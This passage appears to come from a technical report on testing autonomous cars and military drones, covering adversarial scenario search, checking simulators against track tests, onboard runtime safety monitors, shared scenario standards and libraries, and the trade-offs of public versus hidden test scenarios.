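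Do and colleagues argue that a search guided only by crashes can exploit loopholes in the simulator or keep finding the same narrow family of failures. They report that retraining on scenes proposed by their diagnostic method, SPHINX, improved several driving programs more consistently than existing methods did. This result is useful to developers, but an evaluator would also want to know how many separate weaknesses the scenes revealed and how many of the scenes could occur on a real road.

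### Implausible and unavoidable crashes

The main objection to all these searches is that they find crashes that would never happen or that no driver could avoid. Lee and colleagues accept that a search can almost always reach a failure, because an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment. Feng and colleagues trained traffic simply to cause crashes, and the cars coordinated in a way that human drivers rarely do by accident: one cut in front, a second moved across from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right, until the autonomous car had nowhere to go.

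Testers can reduce the number of very unlikely failures that a search returns. Adaptive stress testing does this by favoring likely events, and testers can also discard failures below a chosen probability. Importance sampling gives an improbable crash a low weight, so it has little effect on the estimated crash rate even if it appears often in simulation.

However, likelihood scores can be misleading. Lee and colleagues describe a near collision in which one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply, and judge this combination very unlikely in practice. Yet its likelihood score was about 12 times that of another near collision, in which the aircraft crossed during a pilot's response delay. The scores are hard to compare because they are probability densities, not probabilities, and the two encounters lasted 48 and 36 seconds. The traffic model is also least reliable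 for rare behaviour, because it has the fewest examples of it. Expert review is therefore still necessary.

Testers can also check whether the system could have avoided the crash. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 8 metres ahead of the delivery car, which is travelling at 10 m/s. If braking immediately slows the car at 7.6 m/s², it needs 6.6 metres to stop, so it must react within 0.14 seconds. The UN's model driver would hit the pedestrian. A tester might conclude that the crash was unavoidable and discard the case.

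But the car could have slowed down before it reached the van. At 5 m/s, with a half-second reaction time, it would stop in about 4 metres. An avoidability check should therefore start several seconds before the danger appears. Otherwise it will classify a collision as unavoidable even when the car was driving too fast past a place where someone could be hidden.

If TCAS avoids a near collision that ACAS X doesn't, it was probably avoidable. This isn't conclusive, because the simulated pilots may behave differently once the two systems give different advice.

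Strict filters can remove real dangers. A rule that all other drivers must obey the law would exclude the Austin incident in January 2026, when five other vehicles also passed the stopped school bus. Labeling scenes as likely, unlikely or unavoidable is better than deleting them. Engineers can then fix the likely, avoidable failures first and still examine the others for faults that might appear in a more ordinary scene.

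In military use, three enemy drones may deliberately box in another drone, so testers should constrain the simulated opponent by its physical limits, such as how many drones it has, how fast they fly and what their sensors can detect.

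## Checking simulation against physical tests

The result of a simulated test, whether a crash or a safe run, is a prediction about the real vehicle. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of how such predictions go wrong. When a simulator is easier than the real world, the car passes tests that it would fail on the street, which creates *false confidence*. A harder simulator creates *false alarms*, and engineers waste time fixing faults that exist only in the model. Testers can discover these errors only by running some of the same scenarios physically.

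### Validity for a stated use

*Simulation validity* is how well simulated results predict real ones for a stated use. A simulator that predicts the delivery car's stopping distance to within half a metre on dry asphalt may be good enough for setting a safe following distance but useless for learning whether the cameras can read a worker's sign in the rain. Calling a simulator "validated" therefore means little without naming the quantity it predicts, the conditions, and the error the decision can tolerate.

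Testers need to check several parts of the simulation separately. The vehicle's motion is usually the easiest to check, because they can brake and steer the real car on a track and compare its path with the simulated one. They can also compare the speeds, gaps and reaction times of other simulated road users with those in recorded traffic, though recordings contain few examples of rare behaviour.

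Sensors are harder to simulate. *Lidar*, which measures distance with laser pulses, works less well in rain, fog, snow and dust because the particles absorb and scatter the light. *Tailoring the Digital Twin for Autonomous Systems Development and Testing* (Bergin, Carden and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Army simulator for driverless trucks, built on the Unreal game engine. The engine models these particles poorly, so its simulated lidar typically works better in bad weather than a real one, which can give engineers false confidence. The Army therefore uses a separate program to calculate how much of each laser beam returns. Engineers check this program against the manufacturer's data sheet, then against laboratory tests, and finally outdoors, first in clear air and then in bad weather. They may have to adjust the model again whenever the manufacturer updates the sensor's internal software.

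The last part is timing, because a fast laboratory computer can hide late decisions. At 15 m/s, a car travels 1.5 metres during a delay of 100 milliseconds. Researchers have paid much less attention to timing than to sensors and traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues count 105 studies concerned with perception, but only two that try to narrow the gap between simulation and physical tests by modelling the computer's speed.

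A simulation can match the whole car's result even when its parts are wrong, because errors can cancel out. Suppose the real car detects a worker at 44 metres and needs 24 metres to stop, while the simulated car detects him at 36 and needs 16. Both stop 20 metres short of him, so the simulation appears accurate. If fog then halves both detection distances, the real car has 22 metres and hits the worker, but the simulated car has 18 and stops two metres short.

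### The test cycle

The Department of Defense's advice to save physical tests for uncertain conditions is part of a cycle in which the physical tests also check the simulations. Suppose the delivery car's team simulates 100,000 roadworks scenes. In 95,000 the car stops with more than five metres to spare, and in 1,000 it hits the worker every time. The team sets both groups aside and picks 20 of the remaining 4,000, all close calls, to test on the track.

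If the real car needs 1.5 metres more to stop on wet ground than the simulated one, the guidebook recommends looking first for a flaw in the model or its assumptions. The team might measure the tyres' grip, correct the model and rerun all 100,000 scenes. Some of the 95,000 comfortable stops will now be close calls, and the team will test a few of those on the track in the next round. Once the simulated and physical results agree, the team includes more of the car in the test. It might begin with one camera and its detection software, add the rest of the perception system, and then test the complete car.

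In this cycle, the team decides which scenes to discard using a model that may be wrong, so it should test on the track a few scenes that the simulator rates as comfortably safe. It also needs new track runs to check a repaired model, since a model tuned to match 20 runs will match those 20 even if it is wrong elsewhere.

The guidebook advises comparing the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose the real and simulated cars both stop three metres short of the worker on average. If the real distances have a standard deviation of 1.5 metres and follow a normal distribution, the real car will hit the worker in about 2.3% of runs. If the simulated distances have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the simulated car will practically never hit the worker.

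### From software to the street

Between a pure simulation and a public road, testers can replace the simulated parts with real ones a few at a time.

| Stage | What is real | What it adds | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The driving software | Huge numbers of scenarios, often faster than real time | Everything around the software is a model |
| Processor-in-the-loop | The vehicle's own computer as well | Late decisions and overloaded processors | Runs only in real time |
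| Vehicle on a test stand | The vehicle, with its wheels on rollers or belts | The real engine, steering and brakes | Simulated sensor data and no real road |
| Mixed live and simulated test | The vehicle, moving on a track or range | Real motion, wind and terrain | Complex links between the vehicle and the simulation |
| Closed track or range | The sensors' view as well, with dummies for people | Real light, dirt and reflections | Few runs, many staff |
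| Field use | Everything | Conditions nobody planned | Risk to the public and little control |

*Processor-in-the-loop* testing runs the driving software on the computer that the vehicle will carry, connected to a real-time simulation, to check that decisions arrive in time. Because the simulation can't run faster than real time, 100,000 half-minute scenes take 35 days on one such computer. Some driving software works properly only in real time, so ordinary simulations of it can't safely run faster either.

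Bergin and colleagues report that the Army's test centre at Aberdeen, Maryland, often received autonomous vehicles only weeks before soldiers were due to try them, too late to run every planned scenario. From 2020 to 2022 the centre developed a set of virtual test tools for about $16 million. A study of an earlier vehicle estimated that the tools could have run that vehicle's test scenarios in 2.5 hours instead of the 8 to 10 weeks they took on the track, at a fiftieth of the cost. If a track campaign costs $1 million, this projection means each virtual replacement would save $980,000, and the tools would pay for themselves after 17 campaigns. The Army still expects to need live tests, though fewer of them.

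Military testers classify the elements of a mixed test as *live*, *virtual* or *constructive*. Live means real equipment in a real place, virtual means people operating simulated equipment, and constructive means simulated people operating simulated equipment. In one exercise, a real drone and a pilot in a flight simulator might together hunt fifty vehicles that exist only in a computer. The guidebook suggests starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures.

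Testers can also move gradually to more expensive hardware for the live part of a test. Software meant for a fighter aircraft could fly first on a foam hobby aeroplane, then on a small military drone, then on the X-62A, a fighter modified for research, and only then on its intended aircraft. Losing one of the early aircraft costs little, but each step up requires new evidence about speed, handling and sensors.

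### A pedestrian who hesitates

The clearest published comparison of simulation and track tests is small and several years old. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares runs of the same scenarios in a simulator and at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. A Lincoln saloon running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, turned right at a junction where a pedestrian started to cross, stopped halfway and then walked on. The researchers built a detailed 3D copy of the site for the simulator from camera and lidar recordings they made while driving around it.

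The simulations varied when the pedestrian set off, how far he walked before hesitating, and how long he paused. A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe, and no simple rule linked the three settings to the outcome.

The researchers chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe, three safe but close to unsafe, and two comfortably safe. A motor pulled a soft dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete about 25 runs, or roughly two and a half hours of staff time per run. The published results cover 23 runs.

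| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 23 |

Testers can calculate several error rates from such a table, and each measures something different. The simulator predicted that eight runs would be unsafe, but three were safe on the track, so 38% of its warnings were false alarms. It predicted that 15 runs would be safe, but one of them (7%) was unsafe. That run was one of six that were unsafe on the track, so the simulator missed 17% of the unsafe runs.

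Simulation and track tests agreed in 19 of 23 runs, or 83%, but overall agreement is a poor measure when most runs are safe. A simulator that labelled every run safe would have agreed with the track tests in 17 of 23 runs, or 74%, while missing every failure.

The sample is also too small to estimate rates precisely. One unsafe run in 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32% even if the runs were independent, and they weren't, because the researchers repeated seven cases two to five times each.

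#### How the choice of cases changes the result

The simulator could miss a much larger share of failures in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately took many unsafe cases to the track. Suppose the rates in the table held for all the simulated cases. Of 1,000 cases, the simulator would flag 20, and about 12 or 13 of those would be unsafe on the track. It would pass the other 980, but 7% of them, about 65, would be unsafe on the track. The simulator would then have missed 84% of the real failures instead of 17%.

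That figure is probably too high, since 10 of the 15 supposedly safe runs came from cases close to the unsafe ones, and the five comfortably safe runs had no failures. But five runs are too few to establish a low failure rate across 980 cases. A team that wants to know how many failures its simulator misses needs to test a random sample of the simulated passes on the track, along with the interesting cases.

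The one missed failure supports this advice. In simulation, the car and pedestrian stayed at least 5.85 metres apart, a wider gap than in one of the two cases that the researchers classed as comfortably safe. On the track, the smallest gap was 1.94 metres in the first run, 6.36 metres in the second and 5.73 metres in the third.

#### Where the differences came from

Part of the disagreement between the simulation and the physical tests came from how the track tests were run. The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone watched a countdown and triggered it by hand. In five runs of one case, the smallest gap ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. A physical test is evidence about the intended scenario only if the testers reproduced that scenario.

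To separate these errors, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the pedestrian's real timing from each run. They compared the car's paths with a measure that gives a score of 1 to two paths that stay one metre apart. The simulated paths scored between 0.9 and 1.4 against the real ones. Repeated simulations of the same run scored only 0.17 to 0.37 when compared with each other, so random variation in the simulator explains little of the gap. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope.

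A simulated run and a real one can also get the same verdict for different reasons. In the only collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four other unsafe runs, it kept switching between giving way and going first, and in one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. If the simulated car had come too close because of bad planning and the real one because of bad detection, the runs would still count as agreeing in the table, but repairing the planning would not fix the real car's fault. Comparing the internal logs from both runs would show the difference.

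### The evidence since 2020

Researchers have published many comparisons since, but few report the results needed to fill in the table above. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 132 compared simulation directly with real data or matched a simulated run to a real one. Only 34 reported safety outcomes, such as collisions or near misses, and eight reported pass rates or disengagements. Far more measured how well detection software performed on simulated sensor data, or how closely simulated speeds and paths followed real ones.

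Those measurements help engineers improve a simulator, but they don't show how far to trust its results, because a small error in the simulated image may have no effect on the driving or may hide a pedestrian. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 61 studies that reported more than one family of measurement, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour. Even these studies don't generally establish which discrepancy changed a test's result.

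The physical side of the comparison is often incomplete as well. Recorded camera images are enough to check whether detection software performs equally well on real and simulated pictures, but, as in log replay, they can't confirm that the car would have stopped. In 55 studies, the reference data for the scene, the sensing and the control of the vehicle were all real, and 50 of those studies included experiments with physical vehicles or hardware. Sixteen studies made no substantive comparison.

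Lambertenghi and colleagues also cite experiments in which failures found in simulation only partly carried over to physical vehicles, and others in which two simulators disagreed about the same driving software. The evidence therefore supports using simulation to choose track tests, as Fremont and colleagues did, but gives much weaker support for accepting a simulated pass without a physical check.

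### Learned sensor simulation and world models

Conventional simulators draw a scene from hand-built models of roads, cars and light. Developers increasingly build the scene from recordings instead. In *neural rendering*, a program learns a three-dimensional model of the street from the camera and lidar data of a drive, then calculates what the sensors would have recorded from a slightly different position. This extends log replay to cases where the car leaves its recorded path. The program must still estimate surfaces the sensors never recorded, such as the far side of a parked van, and these estimates matter most when the car swerves.

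A *generative world model* learns from large amounts of video to predict the next sensor images from the previous ones and the car's actions, so it can produce scenes that nobody recorded. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, introduced GAIA-2 in March 2025. It generates video for several cameras at once and lets engineers set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. In February 2026 Waymo presented a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces lidar data as well as camera images, and the company's examples included a tornado and an elephant in the road.

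Such scenes are useful for finding faults because engineers can examine any failure that occurs. To use them to show that a car is safe, engineers need evidence that the car would behave the same way in the real event. A realistic appearance is weak evidence of that. Eighteen of the studies in the 2026 review used scores that compare the overall statistics of generated and real pictures. A world model could score well while garbling the lettering on a worker's sign, because the sign takes up a tiny part of a few pictures.

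An average over many drives can hide a simulator's failures in rare cases. In 2025 Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless lorries, announced that its simulator was 99.7% realistic, based on how its lorry drove in matched real and simulated runs. Comparing driving behaviour gives better evidence than comparing how the images look. But a simulator that matched 9,970 of 10,000 scenes perfectly and the other 30 not at all would also average 99.7%, and those 30 might be the rare ones.

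A developer could test a world model's accuracy on rare scenes by keeping some recordings out of its training data. Suppose the developer holds back 200 pictures of workers with signs in low sun and has the model generate a matching picture for each. The camera software misses the sign in 30 of the real pictures and 10 of the generated ones, but in only six pairs does it miss the sign in both pictures. The generated scenes are then too easy, and they fail to reproduce 24 of the 30 real misses.

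Such a check is impossible for an event that nobody has recorded. The world model and the driving software may also have the same weaknesses, because a company may train both on data from the same fleet. If its cars have hardly ever driven through dense fog, the world model has had little chance to learn how fog affects lidar, and the driving software has had little chance to learn how to cope with it. Physical tests can fill some of these gaps. Three of the reviewed studies used chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray around real sensors. For most very rare scenes, however, there is still little public evidence that generated sensor data are accurate.

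### Simulated obstacles for a real vehicle

Testers can use simulated hazards to check how a real vehicle responds to danger. In December 2021, the Army ran a heavy truck in place on a kind of treadmill at Aberdeen. The truck's software was designed to follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. For this test, a person drove a virtual lead vehicle around a digital copy of a three-mile test track. The testers then put a simulated deer in front of the truck, and the real truck stopped.

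The truck ran on simulated data with its own sensors switched off. The test therefore checked the path from the driving software to the truck's controls, but not whether the real lidar would have detected a deer. The same equipment can be used to corrupt the data. One program blocks or delays radio messages from the leader, and when it blocked all of them, the truck stopped briefly. Another program disturbs a chosen percentage of the lidar points to imitate dust or electrical noise.

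Feng and colleagues ran experiments in which a real car moved freely among simulated vehicles on a track. A flight test that uses simulated aircraft also has to keep the real, unpredictable aircraft being tested away from people, other real aircraft and the edge of the range. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a system called Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments (TACE) to provide both the simulation and the safety protection.

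*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to test a real drone in flight among simulated participants. A ground station simulates these participants, including opponents that react to the drone. It uses a rough sensor model to discard those the drone couldn't detect and sends the rest by radio. On board, a program called the Stimulator calculates in more detail what the drone's sensors would pick up and passes this to the autonomy software. The drone can then manoeuvre in real wind without any risk of hitting the simulated opponents.

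The radio link limits the accuracy of tests that fly a real drone against a simulated opponent. The system sends safety messages first, then sensor and flight data, and stores messages when the connection drops. If the link fails for two seconds, a simulated opponent flying at 25 m/s will have moved 50 metres since the drone last received its position. The evaluator has to discard that part of the encounter or account for the delay.

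### Runtime assurance

The other half of TACE is an onboard monitor that can override the autonomy, an approach called *runtime assurance*. This monitor, the Watchdog, compares the drone's flight data with limits that the test director sets beforehand. These cover forbidden areas, the distance to other real aircraft, loss of the radio link, and the drone's own limits, such as its steepest permitted bank. The director or the safety officer can add or change boundaries during the flight.

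When the drone breaks a limit, the Watchdog takes control from the autonomy software and sends commands straight to the autopilot, for example to circle at a holding point. The director can then examine what happened and resume, repeat or end the test. Because the Watchdog is on the drone, it keeps working when the radio link fails.

*Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) reports tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Watchdog ran on a separate small computer so that a crash of the autonomy software couldn't disable it. In one of ten test scenarios, two small aircraft searched for a simulated vehicle. One found it and told the other, which flew over to help and came too close. The Watchdogs stopped the search and sent the aircraft to different holding points. The other scenarios included lost links, excessive bank angles and forbidden areas.

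Scheidt and colleagues call the result of such monitoring "guaranteed safe testing", which is a stronger claim than the flights can support. As with the drone's missions, ten successes in ten independent trials would support a claim of only 74% reliability. In 2015, the mathematical tools meant to prove the system's safety properties were still under development. A monitor also depends on accurate position data and an autopilot that follows its commands.

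The Watchdog also has to act early enough. Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s straight towards the edge of the range, the Watchdog and autopilot take 0.7 seconds to respond, and the drone may bank at up to 30 degrees. It covers 14 metres before it starts to turn and another 71 during the turn, so the Watchdog must intervene at least 85 metres from the edge. A tailwind of 10 m/s raises this to about 156 metres, because the wind keeps carrying the drone forward as it turns. Finding such boundaries is much harder when they depend on several aircraft, and the Department of Defense lists this among the main difficulties of runtime assurance.

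If a generous margin makes the Watchdog step in 156 metres from the edge, the evaluator can't learn whether the autonomy would have turned back by itself at 100 metres. The team should record these events as interventions, separate from successes and crashes, and could rerun them in simulation without the Watchdog to see how they might have ended.

Developers can also keep the monitor after testing, so that they have less to prove about the autonomy itself. This is reasonable when the monitor has a safe action available. A drone over an empty range can circle while people decide what to do, but a car that stops abruptly in fast traffic or on a railway crossing may create a new danger. The car's monitor therefore needs detailed information about the surroundings, which makes it more complex.

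## Sharing scenarios, models and simulation software

Building a simulator and checking it against physical tests is expensive, and most organisations pay for it alone. The Department of Defense reports in its 2025 guidebook that few tools are available for testing autonomy, and that most of them were each developed by one programme for its own use. It warns that programmes may be duplicating each other's work and that testers and developers often don't know which simulation tools already exist.

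Duplicate models can also be wrong in different ways. According to the National Academies' *Digital Infrastructure Needs for Operational Testing* (2021), each US military programme develops or buys its own models of threat radars, targets and command systems. A model's builders may not know the real equipment well, so a weapon can pass its tests against a model of an outdated radar and fail against the current one.

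Sharing saves money only if enough programmes take part. Suppose a programme can build its own simulator for $10 million, while a shared one costs $30 million plus $2 million to connect each programme. Three programmes would pay a total of $36 million to share a simulator, or $30 million to build their own. With four programmes, sharing is cheaper, at $38 million instead of $40 million. The first programme has no reason to spend three times what it needs to for the benefit of later ones, so the National Academies wanted a separate office to fund and maintain shared models.

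### What organisations can share

| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario format | Rules for writing a scenario as a file | OpenSCENARIO |
| Scenario library | A searchable collection of scenarios | Safety Pool |
| Map | Roads, lanes, signs and slopes, or open terrain | A junction in the OpenDRIVE format |
| Sensor model | The data a sensor would produce in a given scene | A lidar in heavy rain |
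| Threat model | An opponent's equipment and tactics | A radar and its crew |
| Simulator | The program that runs all the models together | CARLA |
| Interface to the system under test | The messages between the simulator and the driving software | Open Simulation Interface |
| Result format | The data to keep from each run, and their units | Positions, speeds and verdicts |

Organisations can share one layer and keep the others private. Two carmakers can exchange scenarios, for instance, without revealing anything about their driving software.

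Common formats save the most work when many organisations use them. Ten test ranges with ten different data formats need 90 one-way converters to read all of each other's data, but only 20 if each range converts to and from one common format. But a standard helps only if designers adopt it. The Department of Defense launched two efforts to standardise its data in the 1990s, yet in 2021 the National Academies still found a "mishmash" of formats across the department's ranges. Designers had kept choosing whatever format suited their own system.

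### How a scenario moves between simulators

The car industry's main scenario standards come from ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and software companies. Suppose the delivery car's developer wants to send its roadworks scenario to a second developer, which has a different car and simulator.

The first developer describes the street in an OpenDRIVE file. The file defines a line along the road, made of straight pieces, arcs and spirals, and positions lanes and signs by their distance along the line and to either side of it. A second file, in OpenSCENARIO, refers to this map and lists the road users, their starting positions, and the events with their triggers. For example, the worker turns his sign to "stop" when the car comes within 30 metres.

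The second developer loads both files and substitutes its own car. At each time step, its simulator calculates the true position of everything in the scene and writes it to a message in the Open Simulation Interface format. A sensor model converts the true positions into what the car's sensors would detect, with realistic errors, and sends the result to the driving software in another standard message. The software then steers or brakes, and the simulator moves the car. Because the messages have a fixed structure, the developer can swap in a better sensor model from its camera supplier without rewriting the simulator.

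### Why the same file gives different results

Even a precise scenario file can run differently in different simulators. OpenSCENARIO can measure the 30 metres from the car to the worker between their nearest points or between their reference points, and a car's reference point is under its rear axle. The format has a setting to choose between the two, but a simulator may ignore it. If the front bumper is 4 metres ahead of the rear axle, one simulator will turn the sign when the bumper is 30 metres from the worker, and another when it is 26 metres away.

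Differences between simulators can change the result of a test. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 26.2 metres to stop. It stops almost 4 metres short of a worker in one simulator and hits him at walking pace in another.

Weather causes similar trouble. OpenSCENARIO has separate settings for rainfall and road friction. If a scenario's author specifies rain but not friction, one simulator may show rain on a road that still has dry grip, while another automatically makes the road slippery. The first version also expressed rain as a number from 0 to 1, while later versions use millimetres per hour, so anyone who receives an old file has to find out how much rain the author meant by a value such as 0.3.

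A scenario file can name a driver model for the van behind the car, but it doesn't contain the model. If the second simulator lacks it, the van may hold its speed and run into the braking car, as in log replay. Unusual actions, such as turning a hand-held sign, may also require custom commands, which the second developer would have to program into its own simulator.

Developers who connect simulators built on different game engines also have to convert coordinates. Unity measures in metres and its y-axis points up, whereas Unreal measures in centimetres and its z-axis points up. The Department of Defense lists the engines' different ways of handling rotation as an obstacle to tests that combine live and virtual elements.

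The first developer can catch most of these errors by including a reference run, in which a simple scripted car drives through the scene at a constant speed. If the worker turns his sign within a tenth of a second of the recorded time and every road user stays within 20 centimetres of its recorded path, the second simulator has probably loaded the scenario correctly. It is worth connecting the real driving software only after the run meets these limits. The reference run does not check the sensor models.

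ASAM publishes a second language, OpenSCENARIO DSL, which suits logical scenarios, where parameters are given as ranges instead of single values. Two test programs given the range "between 10 and 80 metres" may use different distances, so developers who want to compare results must exchange the values used as well as the original file.

### Scenario libraries in the car industry

Germany's government-funded PEGASUS project brought together 17 partners from industry and research between 2016 and 2019 and focused on a Level 3 system for motorways. The partners sorted recorded traffic into types of scenario and calculated how often different values occur in each type for measurements such as the gap left by a car that cuts in. They also described scenes in six layers, from the road itself, through temporary changes such as roadworks, to digital information such as radio messages. PEGASUS published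 its method, but its database mainly served the partners. Two successor projects, VVM and SET Level, worked on city traffic and simulation and have also ended.

In 2018 researchers at RWTH Aachen University released highD, a dataset containing the paths of about 110,000 vehicles filmed by drones above German motorways. It is free for non-commercial use, and many research groups have used it to build or test traffic models.

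The University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI opened the Safety Pool database in 2021. Its operators count more than 250,000 scenarios in it. Some come from crash records and others from hazard analysis. Companies, researchers and public authorities can apply to use the database, and the operators encourage them to contribute scenarios.

The number of scenarios in a library is a poor measure of its value. Twenty-five logical scenarios, each with four factors that can each take ten values, would give 250,000 concrete scenarios, and a car with a single fault might fail thousands of them. Testers need to know how many distinct situations the library covers, where those situations came from and how often they occur on real roads.

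The European Union's SUNRISE project, which ran from 2022 to 2025, tried to connect existing scenario databases instead of building another. A tester sends one query to several databases, and each owner decides what to release and on what terms. The databases need common labels, since a scenario with a road worker may be under "roadworks" in one and "temporary lane closure" in another. The partners tested their methods on perception in city traffic, driving in traffic jams, motorway driving and parking lorries.

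These trials are evidence that organisations can find and run each other's scenarios. Public accounts of all three efforts include much less about what testers found with shared scenarios, such as how many faults their own scenarios had missed. A library could easily collect this number by asking users to report it in exchange for access.

#### What a scenario file leaves out

Companies are more willing to share scenarios than recordings, partly because scenarios are much smaller. Thirty seconds of data from the ten cameras described earlier take up about 72 gigabytes. A scenario file for the same thirty seconds, with six numbers for each of ten road users ten times a second, takes up about 144 kilobytes, which is 500,000 times smaller. It also contains no faces or number plates.

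But the smaller file omits the glare, the dirt on the lens and the lettering on the worker's sign. Testers can use it to check whether a car makes good decisions once it has located everyone. If the original failure came from misreading the image, though, a simulator has to generate the missing details and may well produce an image that the software reads correctly. Libraries of this kind are therefore better for testing decisions than perception.

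Companies also have reasons to keep their most useful scenarios to themselves. A rare failure may have taken millions of miles to find, and releasing it helps competitors and could help the other side in a lawsuit. A library that gives companies access in proportion to what they contribute reduces the competitive disadvantage of sharing, provided it rewards new situations more than variants of old ones.

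### Shared simulators in defence

The Joint Simulation Environment is the main American example of a military simulator with uses beyond the programme it was built for. The US armed forces built it to test the F-35 fighter against more modern threats than they could assemble on a physical range. The National Academies found in 2021 that it was late, because its builders had to integrate so many models of enemy and friendly equipment. The delay held up the F-35's operational testing and the decision to start full-rate production. Other programmes could have used the threat models and the simulated theatre of war, but they had no clear way to get access.

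*Digital Test and Training Range Ribbon-Cutting Ceremony* (Cloys, 2023) describes the simulator's expansion to a $34.4 million building at Edwards Air Force Base, California, and to a second site, due within a year, at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada. The government owns the simulator, and the Air Force and Navy develop it together. The F-35 completed 64 simulated trial missions in September 2023, and the department approved full-rate production in March 2024.

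This history supports sharing threat models, which take years to build and which nearly every programme needs. It also shows the risk of tying a shared tool to one programme's schedule. The F-35 was already in production while its simulator was still in development, so the engineers who designed the aircraft never got to use the simulator.

The guidebook proposes something similar for autonomous systems, a *Joint Digital Autonomy Range*. It would give test teams a common set of tools, including validated models of vehicles, models of decision-making, libraries of AI software and onboard safety monitors. Teams could then set up experiments quickly instead of starting from nothing. The proposal depends on a family of uncrewed vehicles using one software framework, since the tools have to connect to the same places in each vehicle. A supplier with its own framework would have to use an adapter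 or redesign its software. The department has left further details for later editions.

In March 2025, CNAS made the broader recommendation that the department give common, validated simulation tools to contractors as well as government testers, possibly with models of the environment, friendly forces and opponents. A contractor could then find its drone's weakness against an enemy radar while the design is still cheap to change. But it could also tune the drone to the quirks of the radar model that evaluators will use.

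Secrecy limits all these plans. A single test can combine unclassified terrain, a supplier's proprietary software and a secret radar model. If the simulator treats everything as secret because one part is, most of the supplier's engineers can't see the results. The National Academies heard that the ranges lacked a common computer system able to handle several classification levels at once. They also heard from a Google executive that staff at an Army test site struggled to keep track of results on paper.

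### The virtual proving ground

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an "AI and Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground" at the Department of Defense. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) reports that the work was to start with "scoping the technical, geographic, security, and resourcing requirements". The plan did not assign the job to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, the obvious candidate. Breaking Defense called the recommendation intriguing but vague.

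The annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025 requires the defence department to set up a task force by April 2026 to make it easier to experiment with AI and put it into use. The task force must end by January 2030, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")*, 2025). The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* says the act also promotes virtual environments for AI experimentation, training and development, and creates an alternative route for testing new military capabilities.

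In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced seven priority AI projects, each with one accountable leader. One project, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and connect it more closely with development and operations. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that the department also asked industry to propose a common test program for AI systems, one that would work with any supplier's product and use benchmarks defined by the government.

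Each of these could supply part of a virtual proving ground, but there is no clear public record that the department has built the one in the plan. A "sandbox" also has a different purpose from a proving ground. Developers use it to try out ideas, so they want quick answers and freedom to change things, while evaluators need fixed versions, validated models and results that count toward an evaluation.

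Outsiders may find it hard to follow what the sandbox task force does next. The defence act made the head of the Chief Digital and AI Office responsible for it, and the office has since changed its name on the president's orders. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the renamed office to give the public more information, as its predecessor did.

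### Public and hidden scenarios

The operator of a shared scenario library has to decide which scenarios developers may see before a test. Making scenarios public lets small companies use the same tests as large ones and lets outsiders find errors in the scenarios. It also makes results easier to dispute, because a developer whose system fails can rerun the scenario and show, for example, that it placed a simulated worker inside a parked van.

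Developers improve whatever a public test measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their cars, and many earned the top rating. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn that rating again.

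The developer of an autonomous car can adapt to a public test even more closely by training the software on the test itself. A car trained on 500 public roadworks scenes might learn to stop for workers in general, or it might learn that the worker in these scenes always turns his sign at 30 metres. Testing it on the same 500 scenes won't show which it learned.

Keeping test scenarios hidden initially prevents developers from tuning their software to them, but each published score reveals a little about the scenarios. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of its software, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and the evaluator runs them all on the same 400 hidden scenarios. If the versions fail independently, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and the highest score will average about 92.8%. The developer can choose the top-scoring version and claim progress,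 although all 20 are equally good. If the developer also learns which scenarios the software failed, it can fix those failures without improving the software more generally.

An evaluator can slow this leak by limiting the number of submissions and reporting rounded scores. The organisers of the CARLA leaderboard, a public competition for driving software, use secret routes and limit each team's simulator time.

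Hidden tests are also harder to contest. A developer whose car fails needs to know whether the scene was realistic, whether the simulator loaded it correctly and whether a competitor was tested on the same one. If the evaluator refuses to answer, a company could lose its permit because of a mistake in the test. In defence, the evaluator may be legally unable to answer because the scene contains a secret threat model.

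### Combining public, hidden and new scenarios

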